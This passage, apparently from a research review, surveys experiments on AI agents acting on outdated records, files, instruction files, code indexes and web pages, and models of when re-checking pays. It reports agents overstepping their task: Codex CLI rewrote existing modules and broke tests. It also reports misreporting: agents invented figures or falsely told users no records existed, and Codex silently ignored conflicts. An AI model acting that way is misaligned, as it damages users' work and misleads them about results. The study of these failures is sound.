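An agent with good records could recover cheaply. Suppose that it wants to read a file and calls the old name for that function, but gets the output of a network lookup. Its records show which name used to run the network lookup, so it tries that name next, sees which function answers there, and carries on in the same way. Because the seven names trade functions in a ring, this finds the missing function with at most six extra calls. The chance that a change affects at least one of the four functions a task needs is 71%, so the expected cost is

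(1 − C(21,4) ÷ C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls per task,

where C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of *m* tools.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 took about 24 and 32 more actions per task, respectively, than the five a solution needs. Some of these were ordinary exploration, because neither model had tried all 28 tools by the end of the first task. Compared with sessions in which the names stayed fixed, the changes added about 19 and 21 actions, still more than four times the expected number. After finding a moved name, Gemini tried the next one in the ring within three actions 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Real software updates rarely shuffle functions in a ring, so missing this pattern matters little in itself. But the extra actions show that agents that notice a change may still search broadly when their own records could narrow the search.

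Toh and colleagues also gave four models a saved table of what each name did, which the models could edit as they worked. When the names changed, the table raised the share of completed sessions by an average of 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 35% to 60%, although its stale calls also rose from 93 to 113.

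## Experiments that change a record or file during a task

If a record can change after the agent reads it, checking it once at the start of a task is not enough. The agent has to check again just before it acts, or the software has to show it the new value. Three teams have tested agents in this situation. Some agents got no sign of the change, some got an explicit alert, and some saw their next tool call fail.

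### A clinic booking from first page to commit

Kadu and colleagues built a simulated workplace in which an agent books vaccinations through a web browser. A run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from an early version of the experiment, shows the sequence:

- The agent has to book an invented patient, Priya Sharma, for a flu vaccination on 20 August at 15:00. It finds her email address in the clinic's mailbox and opens the portal's list of sessions, which gives the location as Northgate Main.
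- It opens the booking form. This request triggers the change, and the portal moves the session to Riverside Annexe in its database. The list of sessions now shows the new location, but the agent has left that page.
- It enters Northgate Main in the form.
- The form's last page shows the draft booking for Northgate Main. In this version of the experiment, a small table underneath gives the session's current location, Riverside Annexe.
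- The agent corrects the location and submits the booking. Submitting is the *commit*, the action that makes the booking final, and a program scores the run from the booking stored in the database.

At each step, the model receives only the current page and a list of its earlier actions, with the short notes it attached to them, so it can't see the old page when it fills in the form. The old location remains in the agent's notes, whereas in the experiments by Xu and colleagues it would remain in a tool reply earlier in the conversation.

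After scripted runs confirmed that each change worked and left the task solvable, the team prepared 16 new bookings for the main experiment. Opus 5 attempted each booking under three conditions. The session moved every time, and the conditions differed only in the form's last page, which showed either nothing extra, a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, or the reminder, the link and the session's current location.

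With nothing added, Opus 5 booked the old location in all 16 runs. With the reminder and link, it succeeded in 2 of 16 runs and booked the old location in the other 14. It followed the link in only one run, so at least one of the two successes must have happened another way, perhaps through the portal's menu. With the current location on the page, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and never submitted a booking in the other.

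To test such differences, Kadu and colleagues compare the same booking under two conditions and count only the bookings whose outcomes differ. If the conditions were equally good, each difference would be as likely to go one way as the other. The probability that all *k* of them point in the same direction is then

*p* = 2 × (1/2)^*k*.

Showing the location beat the reminder in all 13 bookings where the outcomes differed (*p* = 0.00024). The result remains significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (adjusted *p* = 0.0029). Outcomes with the reminder and with no addition differed in only two bookings (*p* = 0.5), so the experiment does not show whether a reminder helps a little or not at all.

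The display supplies the new value, places it next to a draft that contradicts it, and saves the agent from returning to the list. The reminder seems to matter little. In the early version, where the last page only listed the current record and had no reminder or link, Opus 5 went from 0 to 10 successes out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0 to 6. Those runs were exploratory, and the team doesn't base its conclusions on them.

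### The insurance task

The insurance task adds a calculation like the one for the $800 claim described earlier. One claim is for 1,763.86 with a deductible of 175, which leaves 1,588.86. The limit is 725 when the agent reads the policy but rises to 2,150 when it opens the approval form, so the correct payment is now the full 1,588.86. An agent that relies on the old limit pays 725, and one that just copies the new limit pays 2,150. Sonnet 5 approved 725 when it had no help, and the correct amount when the form's last page showed the current policy again.

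Each model handled ten claims with and without that display. The table also shows how many runs ended with the outdated value, which counts as stale-value reliance in these tasks.

| Task and model | Correct, nothing added | Correct, current value shown | Old value used, nothing added | Old value used, current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 | 0 |
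| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 0 |

The last two columns are more consistent than the success rates. Once the current value was on the page, no run in the table ended with the old value. Google's Gemini still failed half its claims, but because it used up its 40 actions before approving anything, not because it trusted an outdated limit.

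Neither insurance improvement is statistically secure. All eight claims on which Sonnet's results differed favour the display, which gives *p* = 0.0078, but correcting for twelve tests raises this to 0.078. The correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, so Sonnet's, the third smallest, is multiplied by 10. Five of the twelve tests are comparisons that the team planned but never completed, and counting them makes the correction stricter. The team treats the correction as a sensitivity check because it finalised the list of tests after seeing the insurance results.

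Sonnet's result misses the usual 0.05 threshold because of one formatting error. In its only failure with the display, Sonnet approved the right amount but put prose before the result line that the scoring program expected. If the program had accepted that line, nine claims would have favoured the display, and the corrected *p* would be about 0.039. For Gemini, *p* is 0.0625 even without a correction. With only five differing claims, it could not fall below 0.05 even if all favoured the same condition.

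All three models passed their control runs, but they are hard to rank because Gemini received its screenshots differently from the Claude models.

### Why Opus 5 re-checked in one task and not the other

In all ten unaided insurance runs, Opus 5 reopened the policy page after the change. Sonnet did so once, in its only unaided success, and Gemini never did. But Opus 5 booked the old location in every unaided clinic run.

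The instructions may explain the difference. Those for the clinic task include the statement "The portal's Clinic sessions page lists where each session runs", which gives no hint that the list might change. Those for the insurance task define the limit as the one on the policy record "as it stands when you approve" and warn that an approval is final. A careful reader could take that as a request to check the limit just before approving. Kadu and colleagues note that this wording may encourage checking.

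Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet and Gemini received the same insurance instructions and almost never checked again. The clinic task also gives the agent more to keep track of, including a mailbox, a calendar and a second patient's appointment. Running the clinic task with the phrase "as it stands when you book" would show whether the wording matters there, but nobody has reported such a test. Until someone does, Opus 5's ten successes and sixteen failures are weak evidence about whether it re-checks in general.

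### Files that change after the agent reads them

Coding agents have the same problem when someone else edits a file they have already read. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that reads a shop's settings file and sees that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because the old file contents are still in its prompt.

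To measure this, they built ConcordBench-Pioneer, a set of 40 tasks. The tasks come from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one document. Each task works as follows:

- The experimenters save the documents as files and alter one or more of the sentences needed for the answer, for example by changing a date or a name.
- The agent searches and reads the files. As soon as an altered passage has entered its prompt, a program restores the original file.
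- The agent answers, and the answer counts as correct only if it matches the original documents.

An agent therefore has the wrong fact unless it reads the file again. The experimenters compared four ways of handling the restored file. In the *naive* condition, the agent gets no notice of the change. In the *alert* condition, the next tool output includes a line with the file's name and a notice that it has been modified. In the *diff* condition, the agent has a tool that displays the old and new sentences together, and it must use the tool on the latest version before submitting an answer.

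The last method is Concord, the team's own system, which repairs the prompt without involving the agent. It records the file and lines that each tool output came from. When someone edits those lines, Concord compares the old text with the new. If the edit is small, it replaces the old text in the earlier output, so the next model call contains only the current version. If the edit is large, it removes the old output and requires the agent to read the file again. An edit to a passage of *n* tokens (word fragments) counts as small if the length stays the same and at most max(2, ⌊*n*/5⌋) tokens differ, or if a similarity score reaches 0.78.

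The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40. In the comparison runs, the files were never altered.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, three models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Diff tool | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| Files never altered | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

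The alert's limited effect resembles what Xu and colleagues found with update notices. Records of the GLM runs show that the alert worked when it led GLM to reread a file, but in more than half the tasks GLM did not reread. GLM was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after the alert. In eight tasks, it had the alert in view but did not reread, and it got two right. In the other 14, the alert appeared only when GLM tried to submit an answer. It did not reread in those either and got four right.

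The diff tool always shows the agent the new text, but the three models still gave 15 wrong answers out of 120. They answered every question correctly when the files had never changed, so the questions were not too hard for them. In some of the 15 cases, the model probably saw the new value and didn't use it. GLM also had to call the tool at least twice in 21 of its 40 tasks to satisfy the rule about the latest version.

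Almost half the naive runs ended with the right answer, although the agent had read a false sentence and had no sign it was out of date. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so the models may have known many of the answers from training. An agent that distrusted the altered text for that reason would count as having recovered from a stale reading. Runs that left the altered text in place would show how often this happened, but the experiment had none. The naive scores may therefore understate how often agents would rely on an old reading of a private file, which no model has seen in training.

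Concord's perfect score is best read as evidence that the models answer correctly when new text replaces the old text in the prompt, much as the small Qwen models did when Hu and Ramachandran deleted the outdated item. It is weaker evidence that Concord would detect changes in ordinary use, because the prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool and would miss a change that another program made directly.

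Concord also does not edit the agent's own summaries, plans and decisions. If the shop's agent had written "an order of 60 does not qualify" in a note, Concord would correct the file contents but leave the note unchanged. In the clinic task, where the old location remains only in the agent's notes and draft, the prototype would have nothing to repair.

### Changes that break the agent's plan

An agent can book the wrong clinic or answer from an old file without running into any obstacle. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses changes that stop the agent's original plan from working. For example, an agent might be buying the cheapest flight when prices shift, or following a delivery route when a road closes. It has to notice the change and find another way to reach the goal.

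The benchmark has 227 tasks in simulated applications. Each task contains at least one *trigger*, which changes a record or makes a tool unavailable when a condition is met. The condition can depend on the state of the application, time and place. The nine types of change include an expiring time window, a reordering of priorities, a restricted route and a failure that spreads from one part of the system to another. Some tasks become impossible after the change, and the agent passes those only if it recognises this and tells the user.

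Before accepting a task, Hui and colleagues check that the change alters the right answer. One language model writes the sequence of tool calls that would succeed if nothing changed. Another runs that sequence and confirms that the trigger for the change fires on schedule, has the intended effect and keeps the sequence from reaching its goal.

The researchers tested 20 existing models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers, with three runs per task and at most 50 turns per run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best open model, at 32.2%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.9%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 5.1%. Even when a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the best model stayed below 50%. The paper dates from May 2026, before Claude Opus 5, so current models may do better.

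These scores measure success at the whole task, which an agent can fail for many reasons besides relying on old information. To isolate the effect of the changes, the team removed the triggers and retested four models. All four did better, and their ranking shifted considerably. Removing a trigger also meant rewriting the list of conditions for success, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the changes.

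By comparing successful runs with failed ones, Hui and colleagues identified three recurring mistakes:

- *Stale-state execution*, which they call a dominant failure: the agent carries on with its old plan and repeats the same calls with similar inputs. In one run, it keeps trying a route that has been blocked.
- Misdiagnosis: the agent sees that something failed but misreads the cause, for example by treating a new restriction as a mistyped input.
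- Missing verification: the agent adapts its plan, then stops without checking that the result meets the new requirements.

Stale-state execution differs from the clinic case because an agent that retries a blocked route has already seen the route fail, whereas the clinic agent received no new information before it booked the wrong location. Stale-state execution is closer to Toh and colleagues' example of Qwen, which attributed a problem to its search pattern when the cause was a change in what a command did. Comparing transcripts in this way is better for showing that a mistake recurs than for measuring how often it occurs.

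The team also tried to remove these mistakes through training. It had a language model edit transcripts of successful runs, removing blind retries and adding checks of the current state and the final result. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 10.6% before training, 23.1% after training on the unedited transcripts and 25.1% after training on the edited ones, so most of the gain came from training on this kind of task at all. The editing had a larger effect on efficiency, cutting the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3. A model that has learned to check the current state after a failure can waste fewer calls on a plan that no longer works.

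### Was it wrong not to look again?

If an agent has just read where a session takes place and has no sign that the session has moved, it seems to do nothing wrong by booking that place. A human clerk would usually do the same. The intervals in these tests are short. In the server logs of Kadu and colleagues, Sonnet's nine outdated approvals came between 34 and 98 seconds after it had last seen the old limit. Insurers rarely revise a policy that quickly, but in the experiment the researchers changed the limit every time, just after the agent had read it. An agent that guarded against such changes everywhere would spend much of its time rereading pages that hadn't changed.

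This objection is right about blame in the clinic runs with nothing added, and Kadu and colleagues agree that an unaided failure does not show that the agent ignored a known update. They also do not estimate how much harm the change did, because the session moved in all three conditions. The 16 failures show only that Opus 5 did not check the list again on its own in this task, and that the booking was wrong when the record had changed.

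The objection is weaker for the insurance task, because the instructions specifically refer to the limit at the moment of approval. An agent that relies on an earlier reading is guessing at the one value it was told to have current. The guess would usually be correct outside the experiment, but the 40-action limit left room to check, since Opus 5 did so in every run and still finished in time. So Sonnet's and Gemini's outdated approvals are harder to excuse than Opus 5's outdated bookings.

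The reminder in the clinic task falls somewhere in between. It prompts the agent to verify the session but does not indicate that anything has changed, and people routinely dismiss such messages. Kadu and colleagues do not count ignoring the link as a mistake.

This objection does not apply when the agent received a sign that something had changed. In ConcordBench-Pioneer, an alert names a file the agent has used and states that it has been modified, but GLM answered without checking the file again in 22 of 40 tasks and got 16 of those wrong. In STT-Arena, a failed call is evidence that the situation has changed. These results are stronger evidence that agents hold on to old information too long than the more striking result of 0 of 16.

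None of the three experiments measures how often records change between reading and acting in real work, so they cannot show whether routinely checking again would be worth the extra step. They do suggest that it is sometimes better to fix the system the agent uses than the agent itself. The clinic's portal already had the new location when Opus 5 submitted the old one, but it accepted the booking anyway. Displaying the stored location on the last page prevented nearly all of these errors, and a form that rejected the mismatch would have caught them whether or not the agent checked.

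## Evidence from coding agents and production software

Kadu and colleagues' clinic portal accepted an outdated booking, but they built it for an experiment, so this is little evidence about other software. Other researchers have tested products already in use, including coding agents, code indexes, commercial data services and browser agents. Their results show which conditions from the earlier experiments also occur in practice, but less about how often, because the researchers mostly chose cases in which something could go wrong.

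### Instruction files that no longer match the code

A coding agent usually starts by loading an *instruction file*, where developers record how to build the project and which conventions to follow. Anthropic's Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI loads AGENTS.md. If a team switches from print statements to a logging library but doesn't update the file's instruction to use print, every later session starts with that outdated instruction.

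Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with contradictions of this kind. Each has working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involves four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as print or logging. The existing code consistently follows one convention, and the instruction file prescribes the other. The projects cover 16 kinds of choice. For each kind, the code and the instruction file swap conventions in some projects, so a model's own preference for one convention can't explain the results.

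Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice with nothing added and twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file. The sentence was an instruction to give existing code precedence over documentation when they disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

When nothing was added, the agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. The table shows the effect of adding the sentence, with 80 runs per column.

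| | Claude Code, nothing added | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, nothing added | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that follow the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that report the conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs in which all tests pass | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Claude Code described the conflict between the file and the code in all but one of its final reports, so it had clearly looked at the code, but it still followed the file. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also changed the existing modules to match the file. It removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs.

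Xu and Wu attribute the agents' reliance on outdated instruction files to how the instructions and the code reach the model. The agent software places the instruction file in a user message, which Claude Code introduces with the notice "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". The code arrives only as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. This training also leads models to rank an outdated line in the instruction file above the current code. The notice isn't necessary for the effect, because Codex CLI doesn't add one and followed the file even more often.

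The success of the added sentence fits this explanation but does not confirm it, because an agent told to prefer the code would probably do so regardless of why it had preferred the file before. A more direct test would deliver the same outdated line as tool output and see whether agents still followed it, but the experiment did not include one.

Whether the agents made a mistake is also less clear than in the clinic task. A team that has just decided to adopt logging might update the instruction file first and convert the old modules later. Following the file would then be right, and the added sentence would make the agent copy a convention that the team is abandoning. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was the outdated source. The 90.1% therefore measures how often agents put written instructions ahead of the code, which is a mistake only when the instructions are older than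 the code. Claude Code usually followed the file and reported the conflict, which is defensible because the user can then correct the agent's choice. Codex CLI's behaviour is harder to defend, because in 60 of 80 runs it followed the file without mentioning the conflict.

Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for choices about money and configuration. This may be because a mismatch in these choices is most likely to break something, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

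### Edits that agents did not overwrite

Coding agents looked much more careful when *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on *concurrent edits*, which are changes that someone else makes to a file after an agent reads it but before the agent writes to it. An agent will erase such an edit if it writes back its old copy of the file with only its own changes added. The team tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all connected to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

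The first test replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, to show what the software itself allows. Writing through the shell erased the concurrent edit in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Writing through the built-in file tools also erased it in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, but Claude Code's file tool rejected the write because the file had changed since the last read.

When the real model chose the actions, the concurrent edit survived in all 99 valid runs. The model either reread the file or added its text to the end. The true rate of lost edits in such runs is probably below 4%, because at that rate the probability of 99 independent runs without a loss would be under 2%.

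The contrast with the clinic task comes partly from how success is defined in each task. In the file-editing task, a run succeeds if the other edit survives, and an agent that appends a line preserves that edit without ever seeing it. The run counts as a success even if the new line depends on a value that has just changed, which leaves the file with both the correct new value and the agent's outdated conclusion. In the clinic task, the agent had to use the new location, not just leave it intact in the database.

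The task may also lead an agent to recheck information. Editing a file usually requires its exact current text, so agents normally reread files as they work. The clinic agent, however, could fill in its form without returning to the list of sessions. In ConcordBench-Pioneer, agents only had to answer a question, and GLM often did so without rereading a file named in an alert.

Models differed widely in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so results from one model in three products can't establish that coding agents in general are careful. The newest models aren't careful in every respect either. The closely related GPT-6 Sol almost always followed outdated instruction files. Rereading a file would not have helped, because the agent had both sources and gave priority to the older one.

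*Aegis OS* (2026) describes an experiment in which three coding agents started from the same version of a source file and wrote their changes directly to it without rereading it. The last write erased the other two, leaving one feature out of three. In ten further trials with conflicting edits to the same line, the ordinary shared file system never detected the conflict. These results show that unprotected files allow agents to overwrite each other's work, but they give little indication of how often agents would do so if they were free to reread the file first.

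### Tools that reject outdated writes

The check in Claude Code's file tool does not depend on the model remembering to look. Software can enforce a re-check in three steps:

- When the agent reads a file, the tool stores the file's modification time or a *hash*, a short code computed from its contents.
- When the agent tries to write to the file, the tool compares the stored value with the current one.
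- If they differ, the tool rejects the write, and the agent has to read the file again.

A hash is more precise than a modification time, which can change when someone saves a file without changing its contents. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes an agent-building framework that enforces a simpler rule, which is that an agent can't edit a file it hasn't read. This guards against edits based only on training or an old note, but catching an edit based on an outdated reading still requires comparing hashes or modification times.

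Checking only the file that an agent is about to change can miss outdated information that the agent read elsewhere. Suppose an agent reads in a shop's settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free, and someone lowers the threshold to 50 before the agent puts the figure on a help page. The help page has not changed, so checking that page alone would not catch the outdated figure. The clinic booking is similar, because the session record changed rather than the booking form.

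STORM, a system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), can catch this case. It gives every file a version number that rises by 1 with each write. Before accepting an agent's write, it compares the version of each file the agent has read with the current version. If the agent read version 4 of the settings file and that file is now at version 5, STORM rejects the change to the help page. The reply lists the outdated files the agent relied on and gives the current content of the file it was trying to change. STORM then briefly reserves that file for the agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. The approach, called *optimistic concurrency control*, comes from databases. It lets everyone proceed without locks and intervenes only when a conflict occurs.

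These tools leave the prompt alone until the agent tries to write, whereas Concord replaces old text in the prompt. When a tool rejects a write, the error alerts the agent to a change that was previously silent. This kind of signal helped agents correct their notes in ReScopeBench. But the tools check only writes made through them. In the scripted runs by Li, Huang and colleagues, a shell command bypassed Claude Code's check and erased the concurrent edit.

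### Indexes that mix old and new code

Forcing an agent to re-check is useful only if the re-check returns current information. For large projects, coding agents often consult a code index, which records where each function is and which other functions call it. The index takes time to update after an edit, so a re-check that uses it too soon may return outdated information.

*Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) describes a failure that can occur before a code index catches up with an edit. Suppose someone renames a function and updates the code that calls it. When an agent asks the index about the caller, the reply combines the caller's new source text, taken from the live file, with a stored record that it calls the function under its old name. The two parts come from different versions of the project, and no version ever contained both. Shi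 calls this *mixed-revision context*. It can be harder to handle than an entirely old reply because the new source text makes the whole reply look current. The agent might conclude that the call is broken and try to repair it.

To measure this, Shi made five kinds of edit to a real project and queried the index immediately afterwards. When the index combined live files with stored records, 2 of 150 trials produced an unsafe reply, one mixed and one invalid. When it released the source text and records only as a matching set, none of 150 trials did. The difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.50). The case for the matching-set method rests on its design, which prevents mixed replies by never combining parts from different versions.

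The clearer result comes from a comparison of three released tools, each tested in 30 trials with one renamed function. CodeGraph gave a mixed reply in all 30 trials while refreshing itself. So did codebase-memory-mcp, which Shi queried before running the manual update that its documentation calls for. Codetrip, Shi's own tool, gave none. The experiment didn't include a language model, so it shows that agents can receive mixed replies but not what they would do with them. Shi also cautions that the counts don't estimate how often mixed replies occur in ordinary use, because Shi timed the queries to catch them.

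### Services that accept requests they do not understand

Agents also depend on outside services to reject invalid requests. In the calendar tests by Xu and colleagues, a request with an outdated field name got the same acknowledgement as a correct one. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in commercial services.

One service searches for people by job level and company size. When the team asked for the level "vp" and wrote the size range as "51,200", it returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none. With the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter, so it had evidently discarded the size filter. Every reply carried the standard success code.

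The team detected discarded filters by comparing three requests: one without the filter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. If the altered request returns the same results as the request without the filter, and the valid request returns something different, the service has ignored the altered value. They scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors and left out those that the service interpreted correctly. What remained depended on how the vendor had published its rules:

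- Where a machine-readable description of the service listed the permitted values or format, all 111 altered requests produced an error.
- Where the rule appeared only in text written for people, 44 of 61 failed without an error.

These figures are weaker evidence about the vendors than they seem. The team sent its requests through Monid, a platform the team is affiliated with, and Monid raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The services were also not a random sample. The comparison does show that an intermediary can catch an invalid value when it has a list of valid ones.

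The altered values had never been valid, whereas an outdated request was once correct. A service would probably treat a retired value like any other unknown one, unless its developers had kept support for it, but the experiment did not test this. The old name of a renamed field is most like a misspelled or unknown field name. When Li, Guo and colleagues sent an undeclared field to five services, four ignored it and returned normal results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that nine of 13 public services, including GitHub's search and the protein database UniProtKB, ignored a misnamed search filter, and the other four rejected it. Both tests used searches, so neither shows whether a production calendar would create a meeting from a request with an outdated field.

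Twelve language models then used some of the commercial services for ordinary tasks. The description of a department filter gave only one example, "executive", of at least 18 accepted terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. When the team added the accepted terms to the machine-readable description, these failures fell to 0 of 89.

Of the 94 full runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another value in 11 and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Repeating the search without the filter would have shown that the empty result might not be genuine. An ordinary re-check, which repeats the same request, would have returned the same empty result.

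Here the model's mistake starts with information the service failed to publish or report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, finds more broadly that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

### The delay between reading a page and acting on it

A browser agent reads a page, waits while the model chooses an action, and then performs the action on a page that may have changed in the meantime. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 5 to 15 seconds as typical for one step of model reasoning. They assume 10 seconds in their calculations, but they measured the delay that remains after adding a safeguard, which is about 0.13 seconds.

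The safeguard records changes to the page's content and layout while the model is deciding. Just before the action, it checks the record and lets the action go ahead if nothing relevant has changed. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The safeguard added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

The team tested the safeguard with an open-source browser agent from OpenAI on 14 cases in which a page changed at the wrong moment, five of them on real websites. Without the safeguard, the agent acted on the outdated page in all 14 cases. With it, the agent never did so in ten runs of each case. A reminder in the system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. This resembles the clinic result, where a prompt to verify the session made little or no difference.

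Cancelling an action whenever the page has changed can stop actions unnecessarily, since many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. The safeguard also monitors only the page the agent is about to act on. It would not have prevented the wrong clinic bookings, because the session's move appeared on a page the agent had already left.

In Shi's 150 trials with live files, the two unsafe replies came less than a millisecond after the edit, and the code index was correct again within 0.8 seconds. An agent that takes several seconds to choose its next query would usually miss this interval, but a second agent's query or an automated one could still fall within it. An index that needs a manual update can stay out of date indefinitely.

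### How often outdated information reaches agents

The rate of actual harm depends on how often something changes unnoticed, how often the agent then relies on the old version, and how often the mistake gets past tests and reviewers. Most experiments with agents introduce the change in every run and measure only the agent's response. The tests of indexes and services show that these conditions exist in real products, but they also use cases chosen to reveal a fault.

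Instruction files provide some evidence about the first of these rates. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories (stores of a project's files and their history), in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since they were added. An unchanged file may still be accurate, since the project may not have changed either. In another survey they cite, an automated checker flagged instruction files in 23.0% of 356 public repositories for referring to code that no longer existed. This measures staleness more directly, although some of those references may never have affected an agent's work.

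They also traced cases from 2026 in large projects. Supabase, a database software company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library. For 13 days afterwards, a file for agents still listed the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction to avoid React 19 patterns. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the Codex CLI repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers corrected both files. Agents could have received the wrong instructions during these periods, but the dates don't show whether any agent acted on them or whether a reviewer caught the result.

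Tools that reject writes based on outdated information could supply part of the missing evidence. Each rejection records an agent's attempt to act on an old version. Dividing the number of rejections in ordinary use by the number of attempted writes would measure how often agents try to write from a reading that a change has made outdated, without anyone having to stage the change.

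## What re-checking costs and when skipping it is reasonable

Looking a value up again takes time, money or one of a limited number of actions. An agent that re-checks everything uses these resources even when nothing has changed. A fair test therefore has to measure whether the agent checks when doing so is worth the resources.

### When a second look pays

Let *P* be the probability that a value has changed in a way that alters the right action, *L* the loss from acting on the old value, and *c* the cost of looking. Acting without looking loses *PL* on average, so the agent should re-check when

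*PL* > *c*.

The probability grows with the age of the reading. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at a constant average rate *r* and that the agent read the value a time *t* ago. Divide that time into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change is about 1 − *rt*/*n* in each interval and (1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n* over all of them, which approaches exp(−*rt*) as the intervals get shorter. So

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

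For example, an agent read a supplier's price ten hours ago and is about to place an order (the figures are invented). Such prices change at a rate of 0.02 per hour, or once every 50 hours on average. A wrong order costs $50 and a look at the price costs $0.10. The probability of a change is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%, and the expected loss is about $9, so the agent should clearly look. The age at which checking starts to pay is

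*t*\* = −ln(1 − *c*/*L*) ÷ *r* ≈ *c* ÷ (*rL*),

which is 0.1 hours, or about six minutes.

The rule gives a different result for the insurance task, in which Claude Sonnet 5 approved outdated amounts at most 98 seconds after it last saw the old limit. If insurers changed such limits about once a year, the chance of a change within 98 seconds would be about three in a million. A ten-cent check would then save money on average only if a mistake cost more than about $32,000. However, the task's instructions gave the agent a separate reason to check.

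The rule assumes, among other things, that a check always returns the current value and that the agent then uses it. This assumption fails if a code index lags behind an edit, or if the agent receives the new value and ignores it. If a check leads to the right action in only half the cases where the value has changed, its benefit falls to *PL*/2, and the break-even age in the example doubles to about 12 minutes.

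The rule also assumes that nothing changes between the check and the action. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) treats changes in that gap as a separate problem, because a decision has to be right when the agent carries it out. The same paper notes that facts change in bursts, contrary to the rule's assumption of a constant rate. A price may stay the same for months and then change three times during a sale. An agent that uses the average rate would check too often in the quiet months and too rarely during the sale.

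Agents seldom have values for *r* and *L*, so in practice they have to estimate from context how quickly a fact changes and how serious a mistake would be.

### Unreliable checks and the option to decline

An agent that doubts a value can also decline to act. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, add this option and allow for checks that are sometimes wrong. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before it ships something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent cannot make the right choice in both by using a score based on the memory alone.

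Their model can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that the address is wrong with probability *p* = 0.18, that a check costs $0.10 and gives the right answer with probability *q* = 0.9, and that not shipping costs $20. After a check that confirms the address, the probability that it is wrong is still

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)] ≈ 2.4%.

The best decision then depends on what a wrong shipment would cost:

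- below about $31, ship without checking
- from about $31 to about $830, check, and ship only if the check confirms the address
- above about $830, decline without checking, because the remaining 2.4% risk would cost about as much as not shipping

Under the simple rule, a check is worthwhile once a mistake costs more than 56 cents ($0.10 ÷ 0.18). That threshold is so much lower because the simple rule assumes that the agent learns the new address and ships there, whereas in this model an agent that finds a problem gives up the shipment and loses $20. A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does, and its value depends on what the agent can do next.

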